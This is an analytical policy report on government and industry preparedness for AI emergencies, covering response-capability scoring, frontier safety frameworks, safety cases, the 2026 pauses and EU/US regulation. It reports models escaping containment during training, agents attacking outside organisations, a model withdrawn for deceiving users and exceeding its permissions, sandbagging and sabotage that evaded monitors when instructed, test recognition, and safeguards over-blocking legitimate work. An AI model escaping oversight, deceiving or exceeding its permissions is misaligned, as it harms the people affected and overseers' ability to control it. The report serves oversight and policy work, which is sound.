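A careless choice of scenarios can distort the planning based on them, as happened in the United States, where 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a national list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues choose scenarios for variety instead of likelihood. They cover four classes of danger: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. They divide each class along three axes with two positions each, which gives eight combinations. For loss of control, the axes are whether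 few or many actors have the dangerous model capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has been improving itself. The team looked for a scenario to fit each combination and took the most severe where several fitted. A full set would have 32 scenarios, but the paper gives its total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

The team lists 65 response capabilities, each written as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". Planners who use this format have to state what the government would do and to what, which an aim like "stronger oversight" leaves open.

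### One response capability in one scenario

Raters answer three yes-or-no questions, which Mengesha and colleagues call gates, and give two scores from 1 to 3. They first decide when the government would act, which is the earliest point at which the need has arisen, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. To judge each capability on its own, they also assume that capabilities that should have come earlier, such as detection, are missing and that later ones are in place.

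Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. After 12 hours its developer notices and alerts the government. The copies are then running at two large providers in the same country, but after 48 hours they start to spread to small providers abroad. The response capability being rated is containing computing power, which here means ordering the two providers to switch off the machines. The table shows how a rater might judge it, using invented ratings.

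| Criterion | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes | The copies cannot run without computers |
| Effectiveness: how far does it change the outcome? | 2 of 3 | It stops the known copies, but the government has no means of finding others |
| Necessary: would the response fail without it? | Yes | The developer cannot switch off machines it does not own |
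| Externalities: how much harm does the action itself do? | 2 of 3 | Other customers lose their services |
| Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time? | No | Officials would have 36 hours to find legal powers and the right contacts |

If the answer to the first question is no, the rater leaves the rest blank. A no to the last question means that the government must build the capability before the emergency, but it does not count against the capability.

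Scoring harm separately from effectiveness makes the trade-off between them clear. The UK's pandemic planners had not fully assessed the harm their countermeasures might do. In 2022 a government board called this a significant gap, noting that lockdown had contributed to a 25 per cent fall in economic output between February and April 2020.

The government then picks a decision rule that matches its priorities. Mengesha and colleagues try five. For the next table, suppose the scenario rates 2 out of 3 for severity, meaning a global catastrophe that does not threaten humanity's existence.

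| Rule | What a response capability needs | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of at most 2 | Pass |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities of at most 2 | Fail |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 1 | Fail |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | Pass |
| Worst-case | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2, severity of 3 | Fail |

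Raters repeat this for every scenario, and a response capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. If cutting off computing power passed the no-regret rule in 14 of 28 scenarios, it would score 0.5. Despite the rule's name, an action can pass it while doing significant harm to bystanders.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have tried the method only on a small scale. They rated 13 of the 65 response capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, across 28 scenarios. That covers 364 of the 1,820 possible capability-scenario pairs. The research team did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of outside experts.

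The response capabilities that ranked highest under nearly every rule were mobilising the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If a full study confirmed this, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk it will accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because coordination helps in most emergencies but rarely ends one. Mobilising institutions passed that rule in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a system's deployment passed in 32 per cent, the highest score.

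The rules overlap, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Four of the five accept any action with an effectiveness of at least 2 and therefore tend to favour the same actions. The fifth has a higher threshold, and it is the only one that produced a different order.

The raters judged that a government could not improvise 12 of the 13 response capabilities in time. Preparation mattered most for loss of control and concentration of power, where the gaps between what a government would need and what it could improvise were 62 and 57 per cent. The gap was 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could do part of the work. This pattern is plausible, since governments have handled epidemics and computer intrusions before. But the ratings are informed guesses for threats no government has ever responded to, such as an AI system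 that has escaped control.

One scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", had no response capability rated indispensable. Either the list of capabilities is incomplete or emergency response is the wrong way to address that problem. The pilot results can't show which is true because 52 capabilities are still unrated.

The method also doesn't account for what a particular country can do. Raters imagine a generally competent government, so each country would still have to check its own laws, staff and equipment, then base its emergency response planning, including exercises, on what it finds.

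Hammond's objection about staff time still applies. Mengesha and colleagues say they covered only 13 capabilities because their working hours were limited, and a full study with several raters would need thousands of judgments. They suggest that language models could do some of the rating once researchers have compared the models' ratings with those of human experts. A government could also start with the few response capabilities it expects to need most.

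### When a response needs twelve parts

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters found 12 of the 13 response capabilities necessary. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing".

If a government has a 90 per cent chance of having each of 12 parts ready, and the chances are independent, the probability that all 12 are ready is 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28. Making one part certain to be ready raises this only to 0.31. For a 90 per cent chance that all 12 are ready, each part would need about a 99.1 per cent chance.

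If the parts are independent, knowing whether one is ready doesn't change the estimated chance that another is. Real governments are unlikely to work like that, because one emergency law might supply the powers for several parts at once, and one budget cut might remove them all. When parts tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of having all 12 is higher than 0.28, and it could reach 0.9 if they always did. If the parts compete for the same few specialists, staffing one may leave another without staff, and the chance could be lower than 0.28.

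The calculation also depends on all 12 parts being necessary, a judgment made by at most two people. If six were necessary and the others merely useful, the chance of having all six would be 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. So it makes sense to check which parts have substitutes before funding all 12.

### Twenty policies tested against five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, takes a similar approach to policy choices that governments make well before any emergency. CFG's *AI Preparedness* describes five futures. In Plateau, AI progress slows. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete for strategic advantage. In Diplomacy, a serious incident or evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to cooperate. In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own research and improve very quickly.

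CFG began with more than forty policies. Its evaluators judged how urgent, politically feasible and hard to carry out each one was, and how well it would perform in the five futures. They also recorded their confidence in each policy and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty and flagged a policy as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious drawbacks in a particular future.

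CFG rates six of the twenty as very urgent. They include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and funding AI safety research. They also include creating a single European capital market, which would make it easier to finance AI companies. CFG considers the single market critical in Big AI and Arms Race but less urgent in Plateau. It also rates the policy as hard to carry out and politically difficult, so a policy that is robust across futures can still be unlikely to happen.

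Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government must be able to do once an emergency has begun, and they break the answer into small actions. CFG asks what would strengthen Europe over several years, and half of its policies extend well beyond AI, into areas such as energy and finance. A finance ministry could use CFG's list to draft a budget, but an official dealing with an escaped model would find little in it about whom to call. CFG's futures are also broad enough that two evaluators may imagine quite different versions of Takeoff, which makes its robustness ratings harder to check.

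CFG warns against adopting only some of the policies on its list, arguing that gaps would undermine the whole. This weakens CFG's claim that the list is robust, because if Europe had an independent 90 per cent chance of carrying out each of the twenty policies, its chance of carrying out all of them would be about 12 per cent. But some of the policies, such as hiring experts, would clearly be useful even if others failed, so CFG probably overstates how much they depend on each other.

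Sarma and colleagues also recommend government expertise and forums for international coordination, regardless of when AGI arrives. These recommendations resemble the highest-ranked items in the Mengesha pilot. Three teams using different methods have reached similar conclusions, though all three work on AI policy and may share assumptions about what governments lack.

### The case for keeping probabilities

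Planners who ignore probabilities can spend heavily on remote cases. An unweighted count treats a scenario with a one-in-ten chance the same as one with a one-in-a-million chance. Mengesha and colleagues admit that without explicit weights, the choice of scenarios acts as a weighting. If the team added ten more cyberattacks to its library, defences against cyberattacks would rise in the ranking even though cyberattacks had become no more likely. The team's preference for severe scenarios has a similar effect.

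The ratings also don't indicate how much to spend. Suppose a government could spend £100 million either on a defence that would save a million lives in a catastrophe or on improvements to hospital backup systems that would save 20 lives every year. If the chance of the catastrophe is one in ten million a year, the defence saves an average of 0.1 lives a year, and the hospitals are a much better use of the money. The defence is the better choice only if the chance is above one in 50,000 a year.

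Officials can use this threshold even when probability estimates are too rough to rank every risk. Two advisers might disagree by a factor of 100 and still both put the chance below one in 50,000, in which case their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, officials at least know which disagreement matters.

Lord Rees wanted a longer horizon and a more rigorous assessment of which scenarios are most probable, because money for precautions is limited. Mengesha and colleagues allow for weights in their method but advise against them, because weights reintroduce the problem of prediction. Their objection is strongest for cheap measures that help in many scenarios, where a forecast adds little. It is weaker for an expensive measure that helps in only one scenario, because the decision to buy it depends almost entirely on how likely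 that scenario is.

The same reasoning applies to dates. Sarma and colleagues object to the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. They reply that this could justify almost any amount of spending. Preparing too soon also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook, such as rules that favour large companies over new ones, or restrictions that block useful defensive tools. They would still have governments assume early dates for security measures, because they judge that being surprised by a dangerous model capability would be much worse than building the means to test for it too early.

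For measures that make sense only if AGI comes early or late, Sarma and colleagues want governments to state the date they are assuming and the evidence that would change their minds. Examples of such evidence include AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks and AI that automates more than half of AI research. METR's latest results put recent models at tasks of about one working week, which is approaching the first example. Sarma and colleagues advise against tying automatic responses to such signs, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and none of them on its own led to a dramatic change in policy.

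## Technical safety inside the companies that build frontier AI

Frontier developers already test new models for dangerous capabilities, and their policies commit them to adding safeguards or holding a model back when the results pass a set level.

A developer that claims to be ready for a particular model would have to show that it can measure the model's dangerous capabilities before anyone else discovers them, and train the model to pursue the goals people give it. Since that training may fail, the developer must also be able to contain and monitor the model. It must keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computers could run. It must also be able to stop a training run or cancel a release when something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic had to do much of this under pressure in 2026, which gives some evidence of how well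 they can do it.

### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the ways AGI could severely harm humanity into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

A hospital could suffer from all four kinds of risk. If a criminal uses a model to break into its network, that is misuse. If an AI agent clearing a backlog of bills switches off a security check that slows it down, despite being told to leave such checks alone, that is misalignment. If the agent deletes patient records because it wrongly took them for duplicates, that is a mistake. Structural risks have no single culprit. For example, every hospital in a region might cut staff because its neighbours did, until none of them could work by hand when the software failed.

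Google DeepMind concentrates on misuse and misalignment. A single developer can do little about structural risks, since they depend on the behaviour of many organisations. To prevent misuse, the company wants to identify dangerous capabilities early and keep hostile users away from them through security, restricted access, monitoring and training the model to refuse.

It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build a model with the right goals, partly through amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not easily check alone. The second assumes the first has failed and uses monitoring and access controls to limit the harm a misaligned model can do.

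### From evaluation to release

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of model capability that the company tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it threatens is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The company keeps a separate research list for some dangers that do not yet meet these criteria, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests.

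OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each capability it tracks. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. This makes sense for cybersecurity, because a model that can break into computers unaided could do so from inside the laboratory.

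OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who run the company, which profits from the release, therefore also decide whether a risk is small enough. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" lets them judge how much risk to accept.

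### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first applied its Critical rules to GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, the company announced that after a few days of tests it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI sensibly acted before it had established that the model was dangerous. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, strengthened the protection of the weights and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

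A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but its training data might have included those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Human experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical.

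The safeguards had to protect against both hostile users and the model itself. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. An attacker who made five independent attempts against Astra would still have about a 36 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915⁵). OpenAI therefore also uses programs called classifiers to scan conversations for signs of abuse, and it places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky.

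To test the model's behaviour, OpenAI set traps based on the evaluation in which its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Without its usual safeguards, Sol targeted forbidden systems in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated that evaluation, while Astra never did. But even 300 tests in a row without an attempt would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 10,000 attempts.

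OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, Sol.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems. Everyone else got a version with more safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards may misclassify legitimate work as an attack and block it, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

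The company followed its process from the first warning to a restricted release in four weeks. It also set the thresholds, ran most of the tests it reported and judged the results, so outsiders' trust in the decision should depend on whether anyone independent can check it.

### How a safety case works

A safety case can make such a decision easier to check. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), draws on the method's history in the safety-critical industries where it began. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to decisions about development as well as release, and uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

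A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller claims that together would establish it, and gives evidence for each. The table shows a simple safety case, with invented probabilities, for the claim that a training run is very unlikely to give a model uncontrolled access to the internet for more than 30 minutes.

| Claim | Evidence | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model will not try to get out | Tests that tempt it to break rules | 1 in 10 |
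| If it tries, the sandbox will hold | Attacks on the sandbox by earlier models | 1 in 20 |
| If the sandbox fails, staff will stop the run within 30 minutes | Unannounced drills | 1 in 5 |

A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach. If the three claims are independent of one another, the chance that all of them are false is 1 in 1,000. A critic could challenge a particular claim by objecting, for example, that the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, or that staff knew a drill was coming.

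Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible and hopes instead for a clear argument that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It says a full safety case would need far more detail than its sketches and could easily run to hundreds of pages.

### OpenAI's proposals for frontier training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI models develop unexpected behaviour at each new level of capability, which makes them harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

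The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that begin with alignment. Under these guidelines, developers should check their training data and avoid rewarding a model for cheating. They should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which training must stop. They should use partly trained versions of their own models to attack the sandbox and find gaps in it. They should keep records of agents' actions that nobody, including the agents, can alter.

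Under other proposals, several senior managers, such as the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, could each veto a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a good list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about arguing for safety by listing risks and answering each one, because this gives no protection against a risk missing from the list. He also wants developers to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. Otherwise a company with good containment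 might have no record of how often its models try to escape.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how staff or customers use the finished model. OpenAI has since made them partly compulsory for itself. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A laboratory runs a great many such jobs, so these safety cases are probably much shorter than the ones Anthropic had in mind.

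### Models that recognise tests

Every step so far relies on tests, which are becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could therefore miss a dangerous capability before release, and a model that behaves well in tests may not do so in real use.

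Some failures also appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company gave to a limited number of its staff. The model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not covered, because a system that keeps working on a hard problem has more chances to take an unwanted action. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and then restored limited access. The tests should catch the same failures next time, but OpenAI could write them only after the failures had happened.

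### Weaker monitoring of written reasoning

Developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working through a problem. If the model writes that it plans to cheat, a monitor can raise an alarm before the model acts. This works only as long as the written reasoning reveals what the model is going to do.

OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. These results come largely from tests that instructed the model to hide, so they do not show that it does so unprompted. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra conceals messages in ordinary-looking text.

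The way a company trains its models can weaken monitoring further. If a grader sees the reasoning and marks it down for mentioning a plan to cheat, the model may learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. For this reason, OpenAI's guidelines are meant to keep graders from seeing the reasoning. OpenAI had already accidentally let graders see it while training some recent models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the accident had not damaged monitoring.

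Astra thus behaved better in tests than Sol, but its monitors are less dependable. The company needs the monitors less if Astra's behaviour has really improved, but more if Astra has only become better at recognising tests, and the company has no easy way to tell which is true.

### Different thresholds and a withdrawn pledge

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all the policies it compared set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. But the policies differ in their details and in who makes the decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and a separate trust, while Google DeepMind uses internal safety councils. An outsider therefore can't infer much from one company's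 "Critical" rating about what another company would do with an equally capable model.

These differences matter because a cautious company can lose customers to a less cautious one. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If one company pauses while equally capable rivals continue, less careful developers may build the same dangerous models. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause when its rivals are close behind.

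Shared capability thresholds could ease the problem, and OpenAI proposed some on 30 November. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a threshold. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they could still monitor the model. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce these requirements.

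OpenAI would base the levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Two companies could therefore agree on a number and still disagree about whether a model had reached it.

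### The pauses of 2026

A commitment to stop does little if the company cannot stop in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed work in 2026, and the table lists the main cases.

| When | Developer | What it stopped | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To secure and monitor its research systems | Resumed after two weeks |
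| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To gather more evidence of alignment | Restarted on 28 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet | Training resumed on 1 October |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its permissions | Cancelled |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Higher safety and security standards | Delayed to January |

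Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on what it considered its riskiest work and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. It has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the research, safety and security teams. They are supposed to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

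On 20 September, soon after the new system was introduced, a model in training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and used the gap to question an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

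All three claims in the hypothetical safety case would have been false that day. The model looked for a way out, the containment had a gap, and nobody stopped the run within half an hour. The failures may have shared a cause, since OpenAI was running highly capable models on systems it was still rebuilding.

OpenAI abandoned that run and planned to start again with better alignment training. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company resumed work on other models on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central off switch of the same name that the company announced on 9 November. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission before it produces any more output. Output ends within 35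 seconds of a person or a monitor deciding to stop a job. If Control Room fails, the models stop too.

This fixes the part that failed in September, because the switch no longer depends on each research team's own code. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to intervene. If a monitor again took 15 minutes to detect a problem, a fast model could do a lot in that time.

OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that escaped, despite having a commercial reason to go ahead. Anthropic had a clear lead at the time, in Mowshowitz's judgment. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI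 hoped to train later models from the same base.

On 30 November, Anthropic followed with a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and built highly restricted computing clusters to protect its weights. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total reflects both how hard Anthropic searched and how much there was to find at a company whose weights are worth stealing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered the number typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry.

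Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). This gives staff some time to find a fault before the model can pass it on to later ones.

### Whether the safeguards came in time

The events of 2026 can support the view that company safeguards work. OpenAI identified Astra's cyber abilities before release and restricted access to them. Its tests caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before customers had the model, and its monitor detected the September escape within minutes. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says its new requirements slow down releases but give it more confidence in them.

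Critics can reply that most of the controls came after the failures they were meant to prevent. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the July attack and built Control Room into its research systems after an automatic shutdown failed. Its rules require safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, yet on 7 August it had to pause work on Astra that did not meet the necessary controls. That work must have been under way while the model was gaining its new abilities.

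The safety record is better for releases than for training. OpenAI held back or restricted both Astra models before customers could use them, but the July attack and the September escape happened inside its own research programme. Based on tests it ran afterwards, the company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July attack. If so, it already had the safeguards it needed but had not applied them where its most capable models were running. A safety review that focuses on release comes too late if a model can do damage during training.

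Anthropic is a partial exception, because Amodei says no incident prompted its delay. But the company had its own warning earlier in the year, when its agents broke into three organisations during tests. It also announced the delay while Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, so the decision does not show what Anthropic would do if it were behind, which is the case its February policy change addressed.

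All these pauses were short. Amodei calls six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind them. Engineers can fix a gap in a network filter in six weeks, but they may need much longer to find out whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. No frontier developer has yet paused for as long as that might take.

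## Regulation, auditing and legal powers

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and when to start again. A government that wanted to order such a pause, or check whether one had been long enough, would need information about what developers are doing, staff able to judge it, legal authority to act, and the ability to act before the harm is done.

### What happens when one of the four is missing

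In May 2026, the European Commission had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had set off a debate about AI and cyberattacks. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about it, but The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only public body that had been able to test the model directly. Although the EU had a law covering such models, it depended on Anthropic to learn what this one could do.

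A month later, the United States was short of staff. President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the scheme became compulsory licensing in practice. By his account, the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a few companies. He says nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a developer had to do to get it. The officials had hired an experienced head for the government's AI testing centre and fired him within days. Ball expected them to refuse every request until they had a standard for judging requests.

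Unless someone has the authority to stop it, a company can release a model even after an evaluator finds a fault. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

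Speed matters because some harm is hard to undo. An order to recall a model doesn't help a company whose computers the model has already broken into. If the developer has published the model's weights, the order can't remove the copies that other people have downloaded.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude. It can demand documents and information. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code, as the Commission's *Article 92* explains. It can then ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15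 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

By early December the Commission had used only the first of these powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data.

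In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had broken out of their tests. Both companies had told it about the first incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the reports did not give an overall picture and that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A duty to report incidents can't solve that problem, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

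The EU can therefore see more than it could in May, but much of its information still comes from the companies. An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, points out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results. The AI Office does have expert help, including a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a panel of 60 independent specialists, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

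The Commission's authority over the summer's incidents is less certain than its list of powers suggests, because the Act contains exemptions for research and the agents escaped during internal tests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying a Bloomberg report, reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Bloomberg's anonymous sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January, about half a year after the attack on Hugging Face. A fine could take much longer. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose one, and that certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

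The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that, from 2 December 2026, the same amendments ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

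### State laws in the United States

Congress has not passed a comparable law, so the binding American rules for frontier developers come from the states. A law can take effect long after it passes, and regulators may not use their powers even then.

| Law | Main contents | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Information requests, evaluations, market restrictions, fines | In effect; the Commission has used information requests |
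| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties for AI in sensitive uses | Enacted; most duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In effect since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for organisations that verify AI; a registry of evaluators | Signed in September 2026 |
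| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, regular risk assessments | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration has opened |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duties similar to California's, plus independent audits | Enacted; takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The New York and California laws both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both reserve the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, New York defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or a model evading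 control.

New York's law covers AI companies' internal use of models as well as their products. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from this internal use, and current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. This matters because OpenAI's worst failures of 2026 happened inside its own research programme.

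The 72-hour reporting period begins when the company determines that an incident has occurred. If the company took ten days to recognise that its own agents were behind an attack, the state might not learn of it until day 13.

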